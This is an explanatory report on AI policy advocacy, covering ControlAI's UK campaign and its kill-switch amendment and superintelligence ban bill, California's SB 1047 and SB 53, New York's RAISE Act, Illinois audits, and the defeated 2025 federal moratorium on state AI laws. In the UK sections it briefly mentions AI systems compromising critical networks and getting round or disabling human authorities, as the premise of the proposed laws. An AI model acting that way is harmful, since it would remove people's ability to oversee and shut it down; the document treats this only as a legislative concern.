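The House of Lords then held two debates in January 2026. In the first, on 8 January, one peer urged the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international ban (Westminster Brief transcript). In the second, on 29 January, a speaker compared the task to Britain's early rules on embryo research, which helped to set a global standard before the science had caught up (Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026)). ControlAI claims to have prompted both debates, but García Martínez acknowledges that sexualised deepfakes and the speed of AI development also made parliamentarians more interested.

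On 18 March 2026 Sobel and a cross-party group of MPs tabled an amendment, NC12, to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI helped to draft it. The full text is in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). It would have allowed regulations giving a minister the power to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, in an emergency. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

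- Someone or something had compromised an important network or information system.
- An AI system in a data centre had caused or contributed to this.
- The result posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale harm to life or to critical infrastructure.

The minister would have to explain any shutdown order to Parliament within seven days. Data centres would have to hold regular exercises and install the equipment needed to obey such an order. The government would also have to report every six months on possible causes of an AI emergency, including superintelligence. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* claims that the amendment could have provided the first legal definition of superintelligence.

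MPs debated the amendment on 16 June alongside many others, but it was not one of the three they voted on, all of which they rejected, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The Commons then passed the bill without a vote. By late August it was in the Lords, where peers had tabled further amendments on AI. Lord Clement-Jones, one of ControlAI's supporters, signed one asking whether the bill's rules for digital services cover generative AI, a much smaller request than a shutdown power (UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026)).

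#### The bill to ban superintelligence

On 8 September 2026 Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had written. It would ban AI systems that could seriously damage national security by getting round or disabling the human authorities responsible for it. It would also restrict the "precursors" to such systems, which are resources that could help someone build them. Offenders could face large fines or prison, and the government would have to seek a worldwide ban, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

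It is a private member's bill, introduced by an individual MP rather than the government. Such bills rarely become law because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack government support. The government has said it won't back this one, although it is "exploring" narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). The bill therefore has almost no chance of passing. MPs often use private members' bills to draw attention to an issue (MLex, 2026, *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group*), and this one might still do that.

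### How the campaign compares with others

The evaluation compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. Its authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found, and ControlAI had a chance to comment on the draft. The authors declare this conflict of interest and published their work so that others could criticise it.

| Campaign | Supporters | Time | Staff working on Parliament | What supporters did |
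|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | About 3 | Signed a statement |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature) | 246 parliamentarians | 5.5 years | 1–2 | Backed a bill |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 MPs | 12 months | 3–5 | Backed a referendum |
| Conservative Environment Network | Over 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | 3–5 | Joined a caucus |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | About 50 | 3 years | No paid staff | Signed open letters |
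| Palestine Solidarity Campaign | 1,152 councillors | 2 months | 1–3 | Signed an online pledge |
| Greenpeace Climate Vote | 223,737 voters | 12 months | Unknown | Pledged their votes |
| Results UK (global poverty) | Over 375 parliamentarians | 40 years | 6–8 | Joined all-party groups |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask (climate law) | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 10–20 | Signed a parliamentary motion |

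The paper concludes that ControlAI recruited parliamentarians at or near the fastest rate of the campaigns studied, with fewer resources and advantages than any comparable campaign. The point about advantages is fair. The People's Pledge began when 61 per cent of the public already wanted a referendum, and Zero Hour began after Parliament had declared a climate emergency. When ControlAI began, only one sitting legislator anywhere in the world had signed a statement on extinction from AI.

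The claim about speed is weaker, because ControlAI looks faster only when the count includes members of the Lords and the devolved legislatures as well as MPs. Members of the Lords never face an election, so signing something controversial is probably less risky for them. Among MPs alone, ControlAI signed up about 46 in 16 months, or about 35 a year. Zero Hour signed up MPs at about the same rate, reaching 192 in five and a half years. The People's Pledge signed up 87 in one year, and the Big Ask averaged nearly 120 a year.

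Another comparison seems to contain a mistake. The authors calculate that ControlAI signed up 8.9 per cent of all parliamentarians, against 6.8 per cent of all councillors for the Palestine Solidarity Campaign. But ControlAI's 125 signatories are 8.9 per cent of about 1,400, roughly the membership of the two Houses at Westminster. The calculation appears to include the 32 signatories from devolved legislatures but not the total membership of those legislatures. The 93 Westminster signatories are about 6.6 per cent of the two Houses.

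A more basic objection is that signing a statement takes little commitment. ControlAI's statement commits nobody to a particular bill, yet the authors rate it as a "high" request, and their own example of such a request is publicly backing specific legislation. Signing may still have taken some courage early on, when García Martínez says that supporters saw more risk in taking a stance. The Big Ask helped to produce the Climate Change Act 2008, and the authors credit the People's Pledge with contributing to constitutional change, but ControlAI's campaign has not led to a law. It has had much less time than the Big Ask, and it may yet lead to one. But the authors also recommend more funding for ControlAI as one of the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction, and the speed at which it collects signatures is not enough evidence for such a large claim.

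### What field experiments have found

The comparison has no control group, so it can't show how many of these politicians would have taken up the issue without a meeting. Researchers can find this out with a field experiment, in which they work with a real advocacy group, choose at random which legislators it contacts or what it tells them, and compare the results.

Kalla and Broockman used this method to study access in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). A political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members who lived in the district. These people had all donated to political campaigns, but the organisation described them as donors to only some of the offices, chosen at random, and as constituents to the rest. Of the offices told they would be meeting donors, 12.5 per cent made the member of Congress or the chief of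 staff available, compared with 2.4 per cent of the others. When a wider group of senior staff is counted, people described as donors got access three to four times as often.

These percentages represent only about a dozen meetings, so the exact ratio is uncertain. The result fits the exchange account, at least for access to legislators. But the experiment measured who attended the meetings, not what legislators did afterwards.

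*The Limits of Lobbying*, by Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, reports four field experiments in two American state legislatures. Lobbyists contacted a randomly chosen set of legislators about a bill and left the others alone. The contact had no detectable effect on legislators' support for the bill. This is the most direct test of the question, and it gives little reason to expect an ordinary lobbying visit to win a vote.

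The visits may still have had some effect, which would be hard to detect because legislatures are small. If a group lobbies 50 members of a 100-member chamber, and about half the chamber supports the bill, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 20 percentage points between the lobbied members and the rest. Winning over one in 20 of the legislators visited would matter in a close vote, but a single experiment of this size would almost certainly miss that effect. Running four experiments helps, but not enough to rule out small effects.

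Other experiments have found effects, mostly from giving legislators information they lacked. In *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), Butler and Nickerson polled voters in New Mexico about a spending proposal and sent a random half of state legislators the results for their own districts. Those who received the results were more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. ControlAI also uses polls, including one in which 87 per cent of the British public wanted developers to prove that their systems are safe before release. But an MP learns less about her own voters from a national figure than the New Mexico legislators learned from their district results.

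Zelizer had earlier found that briefings made state legislators more likely to co-sponsor bills, but he found no such effect from lobbying. The difference suggests that it matters who provides the information and how much the legislator already knows. Zelizer also found, in *Is Position-Taking Contagious?* (2019), that legislators take cues from colleagues who share their offices. This gives some support to García Martínez's belief that interest in AI spread from one parliamentarian to another.

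The setting may matter too. Grose and colleagues found in *Social Lobbying* (2022) that legislators were more likely to support a lobbyist's position publicly after meeting in a social setting than after meeting in their offices. García Martínez learned something similar when she was worried about the time and her colleague let an MP queue to buy him a coffee. The colleague told her that visitors who rush through their talking points look like salespeople.

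### Why many signatures can go with no change in votes

ControlAI's 48.5 per cent and the null results from the state legislatures can both be right, because they measure different things. The 48.5 per cent covers only people who agreed to a meeting about the dangers of AI. Many parliamentarians never replied, and those who did were probably more open to the argument than the rest. Some might have signed without a meeting if ControlAI had emailed them the statement, as others did. An experiment compares everyone the lobbyists tried to reach with everyone they left alone, so it doesn't count existing agreement as an effect of lobbying.

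The legislators also differed in how much they had already heard about the issue. Most of the parliamentarians García Martínez met knew little about AI, and several told her that they usually heard about it from technology companies. A first briefing can have a large effect on someone who has no view yet. By the time a bill comes to a vote, legislators have often heard from both sides and from their party leaders, so one more visit adds little.

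Counting votes would also leave out much of what ControlAI achieved. Sobel supports its campaign, and the group gave him most of what he needed to introduce an amendment and a bill. A briefing may have won him over, but the group's later help looks like the subsidy Hall and Deardorff describe, which makes allies more active without changing how their colleagues vote.

In Britain, party discipline further limits what signatures can do. Governments usually have a majority in the Commons and tell their MPs how to vote. The kill-switch amendment was debated in the Commons but didn't go to a vote. About 250 MPs voted down each of the three amendments that did that day. If ControlAI's 46 or so supporters in the Commons had forced a vote on the kill-switch amendment and all backed it, they would still have needed about 200 more votes. Winning those would have meant persuading ministers, who meet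 AI companies far more often than they meet ControlAI.

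## How does an outside group get a law passed?

An outside group can't introduce a bill, so it has to find a legislator who will. In California, that legislator is called the author, and the group can become the bill's sponsor, which means it formally backs the bill and helps draft it and move it through the legislature. Sponsors answer technical questions from committee staff, collect letters of support and testify at hearings. They also advise on amendments, but the author decides which ones to accept.

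California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill on frontier AI. Its author and two of its sponsors then gave up much of what was in it to get a second bill, SB 53, signed into law.

### SB 1047, the bill that failed

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, authored both bills. He reportedly had the idea for SB 1047 at "AI salons" in the city, where researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed the technology. This account comes from Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author favoured the bill and relied largely on anonymous supporters of it.

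SB 1047 had three sponsors, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice (now Encode) and Economic Security California Action. The first two were mainly worried about the dangers of AI. Economic Security California Action, a progressive group, wanted AI's benefits widely shared and contributed CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academics and start-ups. Combining the two aims gave the bill supporters who might not have cared about catastrophic risk.

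The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) later summarised what their developers would have had to do:

- Before training, adopt a safety plan, secure the model against theft and be able to shut it down.
- Before release, assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm, and take reasonable precautions.
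- Withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.
- Hire an independent auditor to check that they were complying.

A new state board would have issued guidance and set auditing standards. If a model caused deaths or serious damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, its developer could have been fined up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train it, or $10 million for a model trained with $100 million of computing. Repeat offenders could have paid 30 per cent.

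OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. So did the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the start-up incubator Y Combinator and trade groups such as Chamber of Progress. They warned that it would harm small companies, and some claimed that developers could go to jail if other people misused their models. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* calls this claim misleading. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote that the bill's "kill switch" would destroy open-source AI, although downloaded models would contain no permanent kill switch, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

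The sponsors looked for allies outside AI research. Encode recruited more than 100 members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and Elon Musk endorsed the bill. In a poll that used neutral wording agreed on by both sides, Californians favoured the bill by 62 to 25 per cent.

Wiener also made concessions. On 15 August 2024 he replaced criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones, dropped a proposed new regulatory agency and limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred, according to Tech Policy Press. The bill now required developers to take "reasonable care", whereas an earlier version had required "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. Part of a sponsor's job is to explain such changes to supporters. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, presents the amendments as the result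 of productive talks with industry, academics and open-source developers. Anthropic gave the bill cautious support after Wiener adopted some of its suggestions, but the other large developers that opposed it did not change sides.

The legislature passed the bill at the end of August. Astral Codex Ten gives the votes as 49–15 in the Assembly and 29–9 in the Senate, while Tech Policy Press gives the Assembly vote as 48–16. Assembly members can change their votes after the roll call if doing so doesn't alter the result, which may explain the difference.

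#### Why the governor vetoed it

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but that the bill was the wrong approach. He objected that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that its requirements did not depend on whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He also wanted rules with a firmer basis in evidence.

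The first objection can't have been decisive, because a year later Newsom signed a bill that also covered only the largest models. That bill, SB 53, left out the parts of SB 1047 industry had fought hardest, such as liability for harm and the duty to withhold dangerous models. This fits the view of Transformer and Astral Codex Ten that he gave in to pressure from technology companies and donors. Astral Codex Ten points to Ron Conway, an investor who opposed the bill and had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election. But Newsom may have sincerely disliked the same provisions, and a 2021 donation doesn't show why he vetoed a bill in 2024.

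### SB 53 starts small

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, according to Plural's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). At first it was a placeholder. California has an early deadline for introducing bills but lets legislators rewrite them for months afterwards, so a legislator can introduce a short bill before deciding what it should say. Wiener was waiting to hear from a group of experts whom Newsom had appointed after the veto to advise on frontier AI.

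The sponsors were Encode, Economic Security California Action and Secure AI Project, which replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Nathan Calvin, who had explained the 2024 amendments, was by then working for Encode.

In the spring the bill covered only whistleblower protection and CalCompute, and hardly anyone objected to either. The Senate Rules Committee (2025) records votes of 13–0, 13–0 and 6–0 in three Senate committees, and 37–0 on the Senate floor on 28 May. These votes are weak evidence of support for regulating frontier developers, because the bill did not yet regulate them.

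#### The governor's experts

Newsom's working group published its final report on 17 June 2025. Its leaders were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047. They endorsed no particular bill, but they called for company disclosures on risk management, a system for reporting serious incidents, and stronger whistleblower protections. They also saw a need for independent evaluation. They gave little attention to legal liability, the most disputed part of SB 1047.

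On 8 July Wiener rewrote SB 53 around these recommendations. Large developers would have to publish safety plans, publish a report with each new model and tell the attorney general about serious incidents within 15 days. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, the working group's report may have given Wiener the "green light" to rewrite the bill.

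In a letter that the Senate Rules Committee reproduces, Secure AI Project, a sponsor of SB 53, and its allies matched four recommendations from Newsom's experts to the parts of the bill that would carry them out. They also pointed out that companies had already promised to do most of this voluntarily. Newsom had said that SB 1047 lacked a basis in evidence, and that objection would be harder for him to make to a bill that followed his own experts' advice.

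#### What the committee added

SB 53 was first strengthened and later weakened. On 16 July the Assembly's privacy committee, chaired by Democrat Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, considered amendments that its staff had written up. The most important would require annual independent audits of whether developers followed their own safety plans. The audits would begin only in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). Developers would also have to tell the authorities within 24 hours about any incident that posed an imminent threat.

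Another amendment limited the bill to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue, to spare small companies. The committee passed the bill 10–0.

The audits, which became the best-known provision lost in the final bargaining, had therefore been in SB 53 for only about six weeks. They weren't in Wiener's 8 July version or among the four recommendations in the sponsors' letter. The sponsors may have wanted audits but thought it unwise to ask, or the committee may have gone further than the sponsors expected.

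### The final bargaining

The bill then went to the Assembly's appropriations committee, which decides in private whether bills that cost the state money can go to a full vote. The committee let SB 53 through on 29 August, but without the audits. Legislators also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Wiener amended the bill again on 5 September, a week before the Assembly voted.

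The Assembly committee's September analysis lists what changed after July. These were the main concessions:

- **Audits:** The requirement for independent audits disappeared.
- **Penalties:** The maximum fell from $10 million to $1 million per violation.
- **Whistleblowers:** Contractors lost their protection, including outside testers who look for dangerous flaws in a model.
- **Stolen models:** Developers would have to report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, only if someone was hurt or killed as a result.
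- **Internal use:** Companies would send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and would no longer have to publish these assessments.
- **Future changes:** The attorney general lost the power to update which developers the law covers. A state department would only make recommendations to the legislature.

Some changes strengthened the bill. The July version defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Bauer-Kahan questioned the threshold of 100 at a hearing, and the final version lowered it to 50. The final version also required developers with less than $500 million in revenue to publish basic facts about their most powerful models, whereas the July amendments would have exempted the smallest of these developers altogether.

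#### Who asked for the cuts?

Wiener's communications director told the San Francisco Public Press that the changes came out of talks with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic gave technical help, and Wiener negotiated with TechNet, the trade association. When the newspaper asked who had requested particular edits, his office said it could not answer, and nobody has claimed responsibility for removing the audits.

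On 11 August OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law lets the state's Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal rule in place of California's, but only if the federal rule is at least as strict. It has no similar exemption for companies that sign the EU code.

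The sponsors' views on individual cuts are harder to establish. Thomas Woodside of Secure AI Project told the San Francisco Public Press that anyone who stole a model's weights could train away its safeguards, so he presumably did not want to limit the reporting of thefts. But the sponsors kept their names on the bill. Withdrawing support was their strongest threat, and carrying it out might have left them without a law for a second year.

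#### The votes

The Assembly passed the bill on 12 September, but sources differ on the count. The Senate Rules Committee's analysis from that night, written before the roll call was available, gives 45–7. The San Francisco Public Press gives 57–7, and FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists 59 members voting yes. The Senate approved the Assembly's changes 29–8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025).

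SB 1047 and SB 53 each won 29 votes in the Senate. SB 53 did better in the Assembly, but the legislature had also passed SB 1047, the stronger bill. The weaker version was probably meant mainly to satisfy Newsom, whose veto legislators would have been very unlikely to override.

After the legislature passed SB 53, the sponsors concentrated on the governor, Gavin Newsom. Encode was one of the main organisers of a letter to him from more than 20 technology and youth-safety groups, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

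### The two bills compared

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main approach | Developers must take precautions against critical harm | Developers must publish their own safety plans and follow them |
| Main duties fall on | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with over $500 million in annual revenue |
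| Dangerous models | Developers may not release them if the risk is unreasonable | No ban on release |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down | No such duty |
| Independent audits | Required | Not required |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computing; 30% for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |
| Redacted parts of safety plans | Attorney general may see them | No right for the state to see them |
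| State oversight | A new board | Existing state offices |

Both bills included CalCompute and some protection for whistleblowers.

### Was the price too high?

Supporters of the compromise compare SB 53 with no law at all, which was the result of SB 1047. Most large developers already published safety plans but could change or ignore them. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own plan and to publish its reasons for any important change. Anthropic argued in its letter of support that without such a law, competition could push companies to do less safety work and tell the public less about it.

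Woodside argues that the law is useful because it produces evidence. Nobody yet knows which harms AI will cause, so incident reports and risk assessments can help legislators decide what to regulate later. Transformer notes that published safety plans could also help courts by showing a judge or jury what counts as reasonable care in the industry.

The compromise also won over some former opponents. In *Governing Frontier AI*, Tran (2025) notes that it drew praise from Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, and Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, who had both opposed SB 1047. Meta called the law "a positive step" when Newsom signed it.

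Critics reply that SB 53 lost the provisions that would have made companies' promises believable. The experts' motto was "trust but verify", and Transformer thought removing audits left more trust than verification. The state can't inspect the redacted parts of a safety plan. If a company secretly breaks its plan, the state will probably find out only if an employee reports it. The law's special protections cover only employees whose work involves assessing or managing serious safety risks. Contractors who test the models could lose their work for speaking up.

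The companies also write the plans that SB 53 makes them follow. The law lists the subjects a plan must cover but doesn't set a minimum level of safety for models, so a cautious company that makes detailed promises has more ways to break the law than a careless one that promises little.

The penalty is also small. The maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and most of the companies covered are far larger. The fine is for breaking the law's rules on disclosure, reporting and safety plans, and victims of an AI disaster could still sue under existing law. The San Francisco Public Press's figure of $20,000 per life, for a disaster that kills 50 people, is therefore misleading.

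The trade associations' behaviour partly supports each reading. Even after the cuts, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further. They called the $1 million fine excessive for what could be a paperwork error and wanted 60 days to correct violations. They also complained that the bill exempted small developers with dangerous models, although industry critics of SB 1047 had warned about the burden on small companies. The concessions seem wasted on these groups if they were never going to support the bill.

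But the opposition to SB 53 was much smaller and quieter than the opposition to SB 1047. In 2024, 165 companies and organisations registered their opposition to SB 1047. The Assembly committee's September 2025 analysis lists nine opponents of SB 53, four of which would have accepted it with amendments. It also lists about 54 supporters, counting Encode once although it appears under three names. Companies still lobbied in private. Tran says Google lobbied against the bill, which could be true even though the San Francisco Public Press reports that Google took no public position. The quieter campaign probably made it easier for Newsom to sign the bill.

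The sponsors probably had to give up SB 1047's liability provisions and its ban on releasing dangerous models, since Newsom had just rejected both and his experts did not revive them. They had much less reason to give up the audits, since his experts had stressed independent evaluation and the audits would not have started until 2030. Newsom might have signed SB 53 with the audits included, but the sponsors could not be sure of that in September 2025.

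### New York: a stronger bill and a similar law

New York's legislature had already passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores wrote it, and a super PAC later opposed Bores when he ran for Congress. Like SB 53, the Act required safety plans and incident reports, but it was stricter in several ways. Developers had 72 hours to report an incident, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. State officials could also read most of what companies redacted from their safety plans.

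Outside groups used the difference to criticise California's law. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute said that New York's RAISE Act closed the loophole on stolen models. The San Francisco Public Press suggested that the New York bill might have withstood the companies' lobbying better than California's.

At that point Governor Kathy Hochul had not decided whether to sign the bill. She signed it in December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it to follow California's law more closely. The amendments lowered the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. They kept the 72-hour deadline and created an office in New York's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

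New York's experience makes it seem more likely that California's bill needed its concessions to become law. Legislators in both states were willing to go further than their governors, and both laws ended up with a $1 million fine for a first violation. But SB 53 may have weakened the RAISE Act. Once California had a law, companies could ask other states for the same terms for consistency, and Hochul had a compromise to copy. We can't tell how much of the RAISE Act's final text was due to the companies' lobbying and how much to her own wish to match California.

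### Illinois and the return of audits

Illinois went further than either state. Its legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026, requiring frontier developers to undergo annual audits. California had planned to require such audits starting in 2030 but dropped the requirement.

By then both Encode and OpenAI supported independent audits. A company's support can make a vote easier for legislators who worry about driving away business. The company may also be trying to shape a rule it expects to face anyway. We can't tell from these positions who persuaded Illinois legislators to include the audits, or whether they would have done so without lobbying.

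Illinois still strengthens the argument for accepting a weak law first. Its legislators could add audits to a kind of law that two large states had already adopted, and they didn't have to defend the idea of regulating frontier developers. The Illinois law also gives critics of SB 53 reason to think California gave up too easily, though what was possible in Illinois in 2026 may not have been possible in California a year earlier.

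By September 2026 California had returned to the question of who should check AI companies, through two bills from 2025. Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 began as a proposal for AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules of conduct. The proposal addressed the shortage of established auditors that had led her committee to delay SB 53's audits.

SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, began as a proposal for the state to approve private organisations that would set safety standards and certify developers that met them. Its sponsor was Fathom, a non-profit that promotes such independent checks. The original version offered certified developers some protection from lawsuits over harm their systems caused. This gave companies a reason to submit to checks voluntarily, but it could also have weakened injured people's claims. SB 53 required less of companies but offered them no such protection.

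## How do outside groups stop a law?

Stopping a bill is usually easier than passing one, because a bill has to get through every stage and its opponents need to win at only one. Political scientists call these stages veto points. A bill in Congress faces roughly eight: a subcommittee, a full committee and a floor vote in each chamber, agreement between the chambers on a single text, and the president's signature.

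Suppose a bill has an 80 per cent chance of passing each of the eight stages. Its chance of becoming law is 0.8 to the eighth power, or about 17 per cent. If opponents halve its chance at one stage, the overall chance falls to about 8 per cent. If supporters instead make one stage certain, the overall chance rises only to about 21 per cent.

This calculation assumes that all eight stages are equally hard and that success at one doesn't affect the odds at the next. In practice the same party leaders often control several stages, so a bill that clears one will probably clear others, and its real chance is better than 17 per cent. Most bills still fail. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade body, counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131, or about 12 per cent, became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA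 Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The sponsors of some of the others probably never expected them to pass.

Legislators can avoid most veto points by putting a provision into a large bill that has to pass. Opponents must then either find a majority to remove the provision or vote against the whole bill. In 2025 Republican leaders in Congress twice tried to pre-empt state AI laws this way.

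### The case for one national standard

Supporters of pre-emption, including trade associations and the super PAC Leading the Future, want companies to follow one set of rules across the country. The National Association of Manufacturers warned in the Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI*, a collection of endorsements, that a "fifty-state patchwork" could stifle innovation. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a panel where Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, gave the example of some online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they could use to do it. Schruers said that such inconsistencies cost small businesses the most and could lead some services to leave a state.

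CCIA's chief economist estimated that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends mostly on how much state laws slow adoption. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate relies on CCIA's own assumptions.

One reply is that Congress has no comparable rules to replace the state ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected to the 2025 proposal for this reason, arguing that it would leave states unable to act and the country without a national policy. Another reply is that states can try out different rules and show Congress which ones work. The Utah Republican Doug Fiefia made this argument on the same panel as Schruers, although Fiefia thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

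The laws on frontier developers also differ less than the word "patchwork" suggests, since New York amended its law to follow California's more closely. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argued on the panel that Congress could create a common standard by matching the strongest state protections. Courts would then settle any direct conflict between state and federal law. But this wouldn't help a company facing conflicting laws in two states, which was part of Schruers's complaint.

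### The moratorium in the 2025 budget bill

The R Street Institute, a right-leaning think tank, proposed a moratorium on state AI laws in 2024, according to Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*. House Republicans put a ten-year version into President Trump's budget bill, which the House passed in May 2025. Opposition grew only after the House vote. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said she hadn't known the moratorium was in the bill and would have voted no if she had.

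The budget bill used a procedure called reconciliation, which avoids the filibuster and lets the Senate pass a bill by a simple majority, but the Byrd Rule restricts provisions that aren't mainly about the budget. So Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who led the effort, made the ban a condition of receiving additional federal broadband money. According to Inside Privacy, the Senate parliamentarian, who interprets the chamber's rules, accepted this.

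The change got the moratorium past one veto point but made the next one harder to pass. Axios (2025) reported that some Republican senators already valued their own states' AI laws and now also worried about losing popular internet grants. Supporters said a new $500 million fund was at stake, but Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said the wording put the whole $42 billion broadband programme at risk.

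On 29 June Cruz reached a deal with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had criticised the moratorium. It would last five years instead of ten and exempt some state laws, including those on child safety and on copying a performer's likeness. But the exemption would not protect a law that placed an undue or disproportionate burden on AI systems, and a law written specifically for AI might well do that. The legal research group LawAI published an analysis that night showing that the text might not do what Blackburn wanted. Advocacy groups sent it to Senate leaders the next day, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*

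The same day, Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and the conservative lawyer Mike Davis spent hours attacking the deal on Bannon's programme *War Room*. Davis told Nguyen that 3,000 people had contacted their senators a total of 9,000 times. He also urged Trump's staff to keep the president from endorsing the deal. That evening Blackburn withdrew, saying that the provision could let technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", as quoted by Hendrix (2025) in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*.

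Blackburn and Cantwell then proposed an amendment to remove the moratorium. By Nguyen's count, the Democrats, Blackburn and two other Republicans made up 50 votes, one short of a majority. Susan Collins of Maine provided the 51st. Trump stayed silent, and Cruz gave up and told colleagues to support the amendment. The Senate passed it 99–1 early on 1 July.

The final vote makes the opposition look much stronger than it was. The morning before, the moratorium seemed to have enough votes to survive. Once it was clearly going to lose, its remaining supporters had little to gain by voting for it.

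### How the coalition held together

Encode, Common Sense Media, Fairplay and the Young People's Alliance led the main coalition letter. More than 140 organisations had joined them by 28 June, according to Encode AI (2025). Forty state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress also objected, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

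Organisations opposed the moratorium for very different reasons. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes Data & Society, a research institute, on algorithms that set rents, the Institute for Family Studies on pornographic deepfakes, and the Teamsters union on the harm to workers. They didn't have to agree on which state laws were good, because wanting to keep a single existing or future law was enough reason to oppose the moratorium.

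They also contributed in different ways. The governors made it easier for Republican senators to oppose a measure that White House advisers supported. Their letter, which Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders organised, praised Trump's budget bill and objected only to the moratorium, according to Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. TIME (2025) reported that the child-safety groups and the music industry mattered particularly to Blackburn, because children's safety online and Nashville's musicians were two of her main causes. AI safety groups helped organise the coalition and supplied the legal analysis, while Bannon and Davis brought an audience that Republican senators feared.

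It is hard to say whose work was decisive. Republican staffers and lobbyists told Nguyen that Bannon and Davis deserved all the credit, and an official at the Future of Life Institute largely accepted their account. Blackburn's office disputed that Bannon had persuaded her. Transformer credits Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and LawAI, among others. All these efforts reached Blackburn within about a day, so their timing doesn't show which mattered most.

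Transformer doubts that the result shows much support for AI safety. It guesses that a moratorium covering only laws like SB 1047 would have passed. Blackburn's deal makes that plausible, since she had been willing to accept a moratorium when she thought it exempted laws protecting children and artists. The deal also suggests that such a coalition could be split by exempting the laws that its most powerful members care about.

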